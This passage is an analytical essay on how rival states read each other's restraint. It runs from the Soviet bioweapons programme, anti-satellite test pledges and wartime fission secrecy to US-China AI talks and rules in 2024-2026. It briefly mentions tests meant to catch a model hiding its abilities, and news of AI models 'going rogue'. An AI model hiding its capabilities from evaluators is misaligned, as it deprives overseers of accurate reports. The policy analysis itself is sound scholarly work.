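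Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former weapons researchers, all of whom had attended briefings in which the KGB made the same claim, that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do likewise. According to CISSM, the KGB never presented any evidence, and some scientists found the briefings crude. Researchers at military institutes knew about the convention, but those at Biopreparat say nobody told them about it.

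The United States tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former weapons facilities that the US government was converting to other uses. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial, and a reporter for the journal *Science* wondered whether the visitors suspected that the weapons work was continuing.

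They had some reason not to be impressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Petrovsky thought the Americans were equally likely to have ended their programme or moved it. The old laboratory would certainly be empty if they had ended it, and would have a 90% chance of being empty if they had moved it. Finding it empty should then lower his probability of a hidden programme only from 0.50 to 0.47.

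Longer visits could be more persuasive. In December 1991 Alibek, one of the most senior managers in the Soviet programme, joined a Soviet team that toured American sites. He recalls in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), that what he saw convinced him that the American programme really had ended. He had spent his career believing that it continued, though Nixon had announced its end 22 years before the visit.

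Disbelief was only one reason for the Soviet expansion, and perhaps not the main one. Zilinskas attributes much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Politburo, wanted money for modern laboratories because he feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that the Central Committee would not pay for any number of new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought that nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

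Nixon's decision may have helped those colleagues because, Zilinskas suggests, they could point to the American view that biological weapons weren't militarily useful. This is a version of leading by example, in which one state persuades another that a technology isn't worth having by giving it up. It might have worked if those colleagues had been the ones deciding. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could answer that genetic engineering had changed the value of the weapons since 1969, and that the Americans would exploit it in secret.

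The Soviet programme was also attractive if the United States really had stopped, because it could give the Soviet Union an advantage that its main rival wouldn't match or even prepare for. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, described Soviet policy on the convention as cynical deception. The renunciation could therefore encourage the Soviet programme whether or not anyone in Moscow believed it, since officials who doubted it had to keep up with the Americans and those who believed it had a chance to get ahead.

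### The American deception

American intelligence gave Soviet sceptics false evidence for their doubts. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. After November 1969 the false information included a claim that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The White House's National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

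In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Historians have not settled how much harm the deception did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes a stronger passage, which says the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

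Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists, none of whom had heard of the operation. The operation doesn't appear in the Central Committee documents that researchers obtained in 2006, and Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme. Zilinskas's 2016 list of six factors behind the decision also omits the deception, but it includes Soviet scientists' claims that they were responding to American efforts.

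The documents' failure to mention the deception is only limited evidence that it had no influence, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision was made around 1971. Very few people would have known the source of such sensitive intelligence, so the scientists' ignorance isn't surprising. It is unclear how the FBI ended the operation, and Moscow may never have received a correction. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had strong motives of their own, and Soviet officials already distrusted Washington. Most likely, the deception made a false belief easier to defend and the Soviet Union would have expanded its programme anyway.

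For more than a year, the White House tried to convince the world that the United States had ended its biological weapons program, while another part of the government told the Soviet Union that the program continued. A state that wants others to believe in its restraint has to stop the work in its laboratories and also keep its intelligence services from contradicting its claims.

### The resemblance to AI

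Biology and AI are both dual-use, meaning the same work can serve civilian and military purposes. Biopreparat could present itself as a pharmaceutical organization because it partly was one. A company that trains a large model to write software may produce a system that can also find weaknesses in another country's networks, even if most of its engineers don't intend this. In both fields, an outsider who inspects the equipment can learn what it could be used for but may not learn how the owner is using it.

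Western biologists' caution illustrates the same difficulty. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in some genetic engineering experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes by accident, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Ferment, the Soviet programme to apply the same techniques to weapons, had started before that meeting. The biologists paused to prevent accidents, which gave a government that wanted weapons no reason to stop.

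Hidden sites are a problem in both fields too, though probably a smaller one for AI. A state could hide biological research in a few ordinary buildings, whereas training the largest AI models takes enormous amounts of electricity and specialized chips. But a copy of a trained model can run somewhere else, so a rival that suspected the work had moved would find an empty data centre about as unconvincing as an empty laboratory.

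A rival may also doubt that the state gave up anything valuable. Davis, a former British intelligence officer, writes that Nixon's announcement gave the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the American programme had failed to produce usable ones. He says the opposite was true. Observers who think a weapon doesn't work will see little sacrifice in giving it up, even if it does work. A government that banned a type of AI system because it was unreliable would have the same problem, since the more convincingly it argued that the system was useless, the less credit it could expect for stopping.

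The biological weapons case was close to the worst possible for detecting a violation, because the Soviet Union was unusually secretive and the convention had almost no means of checking compliance. It is therefore a poor guide to how often restraint fails when a rival faces a free press or regular inspections.

### The Soviet halt to anti-satellite tests

Destroying a satellite is hard to hide because the debris stays in orbit, where other countries can track it. Secret cheating is therefore much less of a problem for a promise not to carry out such tests. The main doubt is whether a country gives up enough by making the promise for a rival to learn anything from it.

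In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other countries also held back. The Soviet Union had tested its own weapon, a spacecraft that approached its target and exploded, about 20 times since 1968. The United States had retired an older system in 1975 and was developing a small missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite, but hadn't yet tested it.

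A mutual halt would have left the Soviet Union with the only tested system of its kind. The Reagan administration refused to join it and argued that nobody could verify a wider ban, partly because many other missiles and spacecraft could damage satellites. On 13 September 1985 an American F-15 launched a missile that destroyed an ageing American satellite.

Congress was more receptive, and that December it prohibited further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing. Moscow had warned that an American test would free it from its promise, but it didn't resume testing. The US Air Force, which could no longer test its missile properly and faced rising costs, gave up the programme in 1988.

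Andropov's halt was a weak signal of Soviet intentions, since a hostile government with a working weapon would also have wanted to stop its rival from catching up. It still contributed to American restraint by giving the missile's opponents in Congress a simple condition to write into law. They could support a ban without trusting Moscow, because a single Soviet test would have ended it. The nuclear testing law of 1992 used a similar condition.

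### The American pledge of 2022

Four countries have used missiles to destroy their own satellites. After the most recent test, by Russia in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter from more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" missiles, which climb from the earth's surface or the atmosphere to hit a satellite. She invited other countries to do the same.

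In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed an American-backed resolution calling on all states to pledge not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to anything, but by the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and every member of the European Union.

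| Country that has destroyed a satellite with a missile | Most recent such test | Vote on the 2022 resolution | Made the pledge by the end of 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2008 | For | Yes |
| China | 2007 | Against | No |
| India | 2019 | Abstained | No |
| Russia | 2021 | Against | No |

The pledge spread quickly among countries that had never destroyed a satellite, most of them American allies with no known plans to try. The other three countries that had destroyed one did not join. The 37 promises are a respectable start towards a norm, but the pledge had done very little to change rivals' behaviour.

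Russia and China both refused, objecting that the proposal banned one kind of test but left states free to develop, produce, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons. A country that had finished its tests could make the promise and keep its arsenal. They preferred a binding treaty against weapons in space, which they had first proposed in 2008. The United States had long rejected their draft because it had no means of verification and did not prohibit ground-based missiles like the one China had used in 2007.

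The objection that the United States gave up little by making the pledge is a good one. It had shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit satellites, and it could keep practising with the same types of interceptor against missiles. It kept jammers that could block satellite signals without creating debris. It also had more satellites than anyone else, so it had the most to lose from debris. The United States could have made the pledge comfortably even if it planned to attack Chinese satellites in a war, so China could not learn much about American plans from the pledge.

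But China and Russia had also tested successfully, so by the same argument, they would have given up little by taking the pledge. China has had a permanently crewed space station since 2022 and would suffer from debris as well. An American analyst could not tell from their votes whether they wanted to test again or to protect their own treaty. Both governments had spent years working on that treaty, and joining an American initiative would have weakened their case for it.

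Later events made the pledge look narrower still. In early 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon and destroy other satellites. Russia denied it, and in April 2024 vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile defence system with space-based interceptors. The 2022 pledge doesn't cover such interceptors, though one that can hit a missile could probably also hit some satellites.

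No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after Harris's announcement. That period is too short to credit the pledge, since only India carried out such a test in the more than 13 years between the American test of 2008 and Russia's of 2021. The American commitment is also a statement of policy, which a president can withdraw without a vote in Congress. As of 2026, no treaty in force bans the tests, and a UN working group on weapons in space is due to continue its discussions until 2028.

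### The fission papers that disappeared

Nixon and Harris announced what they were giving up. Scientists who stop publishing dangerous research often don't, and a rival may notice anyway.

Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb, and in early 1939 he began urging colleagues to keep important results out of the journals. A French team refused and published. In June 1940 the American journal *Physical Review* reported the discovery of neptunium, which pointed towards a second route to a bomb. British physicists protested against the publication. That year Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send sensitive papers to a committee, which could ask the writers to delay publication.

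In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, and they reported this in *Physical Review*. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, Flyorov visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

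He was right about the United States, which by then had a serious bomb project. His letter's influence is harder to judge. Soviet spies had already obtained a 1941 British report that considered a bomb feasible, and that report may have mattered more when Stalin approved new uranium research in September 1942.

American physicists began withholding papers before there was much of a project to hide. When Breit set up the committee in 1940, the government had committed only a few thousand dollars to uranium research, and the physicists mainly wanted to keep useful results from Germany. A reader who noticed the first missing papers that autumn and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred a bomb programme that barely existed. By 1942 the secrecy was protecting a real programme, but the journals looked the same as they had in 1940.

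Flyorov also had to rule out a more innocent explanation, since the war had drawn many physicists into work on radar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he initially saw a 30% chance that the Americans were building a bomb. Suppose he also expected a 95% chance of silence if they were building one, and a 40% chance if they had only turned to other war work. The silence should then have raised his estimate to about 50%, easily enough to worry a government at war.

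AI companies now withhold some research for fear that others will misuse it, and a government might one day require this. In Ding's model, a warning about danger also suggests that a laboratory is ahead. Withholding research can suggest the same thing. A public rule might help if it covered a fixed class of results from the start, since each missing paper would then reveal less about what a laboratory had found. The rule would not remove doubt about why a laboratory withheld its results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety, and a foreign analyst could not tell how much each reason mattered.

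## How Washington and Beijing have read each other's AI rules

Chinese and American officials have to guess at the motives behind each other's AI rules, much as foreign analysts did with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4. Outsiders have an even harder time learning what those officials concluded, because both governments keep their intelligence assessments secret. The public record consists of official statements, state media, and articles by scholars and think tanks. A Chinese spokesperson's condemnation of an American proposal is good evidence of what Beijing wants Americans to believe it thinks, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping's advisers have told him.

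### The talks from 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another round. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

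*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. The statement was a weak signal, since neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles, and neither could inspect the other's command systems. According to Concordia, the two sides then went two years without formally discussing AI risks.

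During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to resume talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but didn't say what it would cover. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

The AI talks took about four months to start. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents on 20 September, apparently at the same talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not on the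 agenda.

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

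The two governments used different terms for the subject. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) says the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's bulletin called the subject artificial intelligence.

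It is unclear whether the November round took place. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate AI session that month, or any exchange of testing methods.

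The main result either side has claimed from the meeting is that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent made the claim in a CNBC television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in a single sentence Bessent said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and ruled out autonomy for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version, but it might not count as a major military action under the second.

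Trump also told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump meant this warmly, but it illustrates the type shift problem, because his term ends in January 2029 and a Chinese analyst would have to ask whether any of these understandings would hold after that.

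### Chinese explanations of American deregulation

Chinese commentators tend to attribute American deregulation to fear of China. On 14 September 2026 the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, quoted experts who said that Washington's anxiety about Chinese progress was distorting its policy priorities. The article, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), cited remarks Trump had made the day before. When reporters asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

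Yoder argued that states with hostile aims usually hide them, but American politicians openly gave competition as their reason, so the Chinese experts had little to infer. The politicians were speaking to American voters, not to Beijing, which makes their remarks more believable. The remarks are good evidence that the US government will not give up much speed for safety, but weaker evidence that it wants to dominate China, because a government that feared Chinese domination would also want to stay ahead.

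Scholars at Chinese universities are less accusatory than the state press. Around the time of the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that the "AI race" narrative increases mistrust and weakens incentives for safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described a paradox in which both sides seek security through technological advantage but may end up less secure. This is Jervis's security dilemma, which allows for the possibility that the United States is racing out of fear.

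Cai also wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Cai wants cooperation but evidently suspects that some American safety measures are really restrictions on China. A new American rule on who may download powerful models, for example, could raise this suspicion even if its drafters were concerned only about terrorists.

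Other Chinese scholars focused more on what the two governments could agree on. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposed bringing Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear understanding and working out detailed rules for it, arguing that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Xiao called for cooperation on a few narrow issues, partly because one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Concordia, which collected these views, stresses that none is official policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

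### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering" and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". The Global Times and China Daily, also a state newspaper, presented Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold Chinese companies back and then build a global safety regime without China.

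A few days later, the Global Times went further in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted experts who saw little difference between Amodei and the American politicians who had rejected a slowdown. They said both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

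An observer who reasons like this can't learn anything from American restraint. If a hostile America is as likely to call for a slowdown as to refuse one, neither choice is evidence of hostility, though the experts cite both. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in the same article, made a claim that is easier to test: American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". An American company could show that he is wrong by holding back a valuable model at its own expense while its Chinese competitors carried on.

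Sheehan and Zhuang found a milder reaction outside the government. Much of China's technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but didn't reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that the plan would work. The two researchers note that many Americans reacted the same way. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about the risks of the most advanced systems and interested in slowing development as one response.

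These conversations are some of the best public evidence that Beijing's policy circles hold a wider range of views than its newspapers print. But outsiders can't verify the conversations, and people who talk to American researchers may be more open to cooperation than their colleagues, or more polite. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves say that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

### Asking for caution and chip controls together

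In his essay, Amodei asked American companies to slow down, but said that America's ability to do so would depend on its lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also called for a crackdown on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

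In June and July, before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government didn't respond and there was no major policy debate. Chinese officials reacted to Amodei's essay within days, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that their objections were overwhelmingly to its portrayal of China. The passages on chips and the Communist Party probably provoked most of the reaction. The comparison is imperfect because the essay also set out a detailed plan and appeared less than two weeks before Xi's state visit, when Beijing was presumably paying more attention to AI.

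An American executive's request for chip controls might cancel the signal sent by a call for an AI slowdown, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks the executive is equally likely to be motivated mainly by fear of AI or by a desire to hold China back. The analyst expects 60% of the fearful executives and 30% of the others to call for a slowdown, so such a call raises the probability that the executive is fearful from 0.50 to 0.67. Among executives who call for a slowdown, the analyst expects 40% of the fearful ones and 90% of the others to ask for chip controls as well. If the executive asks for both, the probability is 0.47, slightly below the initial 0.50.

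The result depends heavily on the analyst's estimate that 40% of fearful callers would also want chip controls. If the estimate were 80%, the combined request would leave the probability at 0.64, and the executive would lose almost nothing by making it. So the analyst has to decide whether someone who sincerely feared AI would also want to keep chips from China.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 could maintain a safety level of 0.5, which is the lead divided by the enmity. If chip controls increased the lead to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the leader could maintain a safety level of about 0.63, which is roughly Amodei's argument. But if the controls also raised enmity to 1, that level would fall back to 0.5. Supporters of chip controls tend to talk about the lead and Chinese critics about the enmity, but both matter and nobody has measured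 either.

The US government also sends mixed messages. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the curbs as a test of the détente. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

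Chip controls cost American companies sales, which makes them more expensive than most of the safety measures Washington has announced. A Chinese analyst who takes costly signals seriously will therefore find stronger evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead than that it wants to be careful. The Chinese delegation would almost certainly be briefed on the controls even if the American side kept chips off the agenda of the September talks.

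Chinese observers may also overestimate how closely Washington coordinates with American AI companies. The Global Times article treated Amodei and Trump as partners, although Amodei runs a private company and the Trump administration had rejected the slowdown he wanted. Chinese companies usually have to do what the party tells them, so officials in Beijing may find it hard to believe that an American executive and the American president were not following the same plan, though this explanation is a guess.

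### American explanations of Chinese rules

China's early AI rules mainly protected the Communist Party's control of online information, as Sheehan acknowledges, so Americans can easily dismiss the country's AI rules as censorship. A rule that stops a chatbot from criticizing the party is no evidence that anyone in Beijing fears losing control of AI. But the later rules on AI agents and companion chatbots are harder to explain as censorship.

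Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer another domestic explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. Since 2017, Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how Beijing judges its technology and economy. Beijing tends to tighten its rules when it feels confident and relax them when it feels behind. On this account, Americans would be wrong to read a strict new Chinese rule as an offer of restraint, or a looser one as a decision to race. A strict rule might even signal that Beijing thinks it is catching up.

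Dodge and Hochberg are much more suspicious. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), their essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, says that China wants international limits on AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey the rules while the party could let Chinese companies ignore them. Second, it is behind in models and chips, so it benefits if everyone else slows down.

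Dodge and Hochberg support the first claim with China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning about treaties without inspections, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do. And if AI is almost impossible to verify, as they claim, China would find it just as hard to trust the United States. They also point out that Chinese state hackers used an American AI model to spy on about 30 targets in 2025, months after Beijing proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation. That is a fair reason to doubt Chinese diplomacy, though most powerful countries spy on each other while negotiating.

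Dodge and Hochberg's second claim can be checked against China's behavior. If Beijing mainly wanted to slow the leader, it should have welcomed American calls for a slowdown, particularly in June and July, when American companies were discussing restraint and China would not have had to promise anything. The government said nothing then, and in September it attacked Amodei's plan. This is modest evidence against the claim. But Beijing may have stayed quiet because its praise would have embarrassed the Americans who wanted to slow down, and Amodei's plan included chip controls, which Beijing had strong reasons to oppose.

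Ma's suspicion of American companies is almost the same as Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion of China. Each side thinks the other wants everyone but itself to slow down. Both could be right, or both could be mistaken in a way that makes each more determined to race.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, takes Chinese statements more seriously. Its 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects them. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent a loss of control and keep AI "always under human control". In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical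 moments.

China gave up little by making any of these statements, and MIRI selected them because they were encouraging. Many call for governance under the United Nations, where China has more influence than in the groups of Western countries that have led much of the work on AI safety. The Chinese government could have said nearly all of this even if it wanted only to look responsible and gain influence over the rules.

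Documents for domestic readers are somewhat better evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, saw growing evidence of concern about extreme AI risks in Chinese research papers and government documents. It thought the concern had begun among elite scientists and was reaching senior policymakers, and it pointed to a major Communist Party policy document from July 2024 that dealt with AI safety. Chinese officials learn what to work on from Party documents, so the leadership would confuse them by including concerns it did not have.

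China's AI Safety and Development Association, which Beijing's leading AI experts set up in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is harder to interpret. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned publicly of existential risks from AI. But Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who examined the association for Carnegie that year, found that it did not appear to be set up to test models in China. An organization that mainly talks to foreigners is what one would expect either from a government that wanted the appearance of safety work or from a few worried scientists who had permission to start small.

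Beijing could make its appeals more credible by adopting binding rules on catastrophic risk at least as strong as California's SB 53. Chinese developers would have to publish safety plans that foreigners could read, and the government would be following some of its own recommendations to other countries. Americans who think Chinese leaders are only pretending to worry about AI would have to explain why those leaders had imposed the rules on their own companies.

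Such rules probably wouldn't satisfy Dodge and Hochberg, who doubt that Beijing would enforce any rule that held China back. They would also be weak evidence of whether China would use powerful AI against the United States, for the same reasons as the testing law at the beginning. And Beijing could make a similar demand in return, since SB 53 is a state law, not a federal one.

### Talking without trust

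In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a common argument in American conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. That conclusion depends on the claim about China, and Thompson notes that many people who make the claim first admit they are not China experts.

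The argument that the other country will race anyway could be self-fulfilling, since equally matched rivals in Roussel and colleagues' model sometimes race only because each expects the other to. If American officials race because they are sure China will, Chinese officials can cite this as proof that the United States would never have stopped. The same can happen with the roles reversed.

Sheehan proposes to reduce this kind of ignorance without asking either side to trust the other. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its own national security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions happen inside each country. Officials and experts from both then meet to share some methods for testing dangerous abilities and to explain what their rules do. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the approach does not depend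 on them.

Sheehan expects the meetings to build confidence in the other side's understanding of AI, not in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans shouldn't simply believe them. But hours of detailed questions often make it obvious whether the other delegation has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. A delegation that can explain how its tests would catch a model hiding its abilities is more convincing than one that repeats its president's speech.

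Sheehan's approach suits domestic rules such as the testing law, which are better evidence of what a government believes about the danger than of its motives. It may even help when the rival is hostile. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard races past a paused leader if it puts the harm from losing control at 1, but pauses if it puts the harm at 2. If the leader convinced the laggard of the higher number, the laggard would pause even though its motives hadn't changed.

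Safety discussions between rival governments could also teach each side to build stronger systems. Sheehan acknowledges that working out how to test for a new ability can be close to working out how to create it. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. But nobody can reliably estimate these percentages in advance. A government might also keep its best testing methods secret because they reveal what its models can do, and its rival would then underestimate how much that government understands.

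Skilled negotiators could fake understanding too, at least for a while. The Soviet Union had microbiologists who could have discussed the dangers of engineered germs more knowledgeably than almost anyone, and some of them were making weapons. Expertise shows that a government can recognize a risk, but Sheehan suggests also understanding the government's interests before predicting what it will do.

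Sheehan firmly opposes using the dialogue to bargain, with China offering more safety work in exchange for fewer chip controls. Sheehan argues that a country that adopts safeguards only as a concession will do so half-heartedly, and that in that case the Americans should walk away. This seems right about safeguards that need constant effort and judgement, such as looking for unexpected behaviour in a new model, but less obviously right about a cap on the size of training runs, which a reluctant government could keep to if someone was checking.

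The first session took place within the trade consultations, which exist for bargaining, and Bessent, who speaks for the American side on AI, also negotiates tariffs. Cai wants cooperation to rest on reciprocity, by which she means exchanging incident reports and testing methods, not chips. The two sides could probably accept both positions as long as nobody tried to put a value on each exchange.

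### Why the two governments started talking

The record since 2023 hardly supports the idea that domestic restraint makes international talks possible. If restraint had this effect, Washington and Beijing should have held talks more often when they were regulating AI more strictly.

| Period | American national policy | Chinese rules | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Biden's executive order in force | Expanding | Agreed, then held in Geneva |
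| June 2024 to January 2025 | Same order in force | Expanding | No second round, but a statement on nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | Order revoked, with an emphasis on speed | Expanding | None |
| May to November 2026 | Emphasis on leading China | Expanding | Dialogue, incident channel and a reported understanding on military AI |

China added rules throughout, including during the two years without formal talks, so Chinese regulation was not enough to bring the United States into talks. American restraint was evidently not necessary either, since the United States agreed to the 2026 talks 16 months after revoking its main national safety rule. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

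The strongest case for an effect comes from 2023. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, and he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI just over two weeks later. But diplomats had been preparing the Biden-Xi summit for months, and both countries had just signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. The order may have helped by showing that the Americans were serious, though nobody has published a Chinese document to that effect.

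Security incidents look like a better explanation for the events of 2026. Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, five weeks before the Beijing summit. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors fits the fear that criminals or terrorists would soon have similar tools. During the summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with China's main intelligence agency, published an essay that cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. News stories about AI models "going rogue" continued over the summer, and in September the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

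Chinese interest in talks predated the incidents, though. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for new government talks in January 2026, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Xiao proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents on 12 May, before most of the summer's stories. The incidents may have made talks easier for both leaders to justify. Bessent has given the official American reasons for talks, but China's foreign ministry has said very little about China's reasons.

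Domestic rules probably influenced what the officials could discuss. Bessent hoped to exchange methods for testing models before release, and China has required tests of many public AI services for several years. Without testing programmes, the two governments would have had little to exchange. Domestic safety work may therefore make talks more useful even if it does not cause them.

Improved trade relations may explain the AI dialogue better than either rules or incidents do. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and they agreed on the dialogue alongside tariff cuts and new bodies for trade and investment. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue continued, that would be fairly good evidence that concern about AI itself was keeping the two governments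 talking.

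## Proposals for making AI restraint believable

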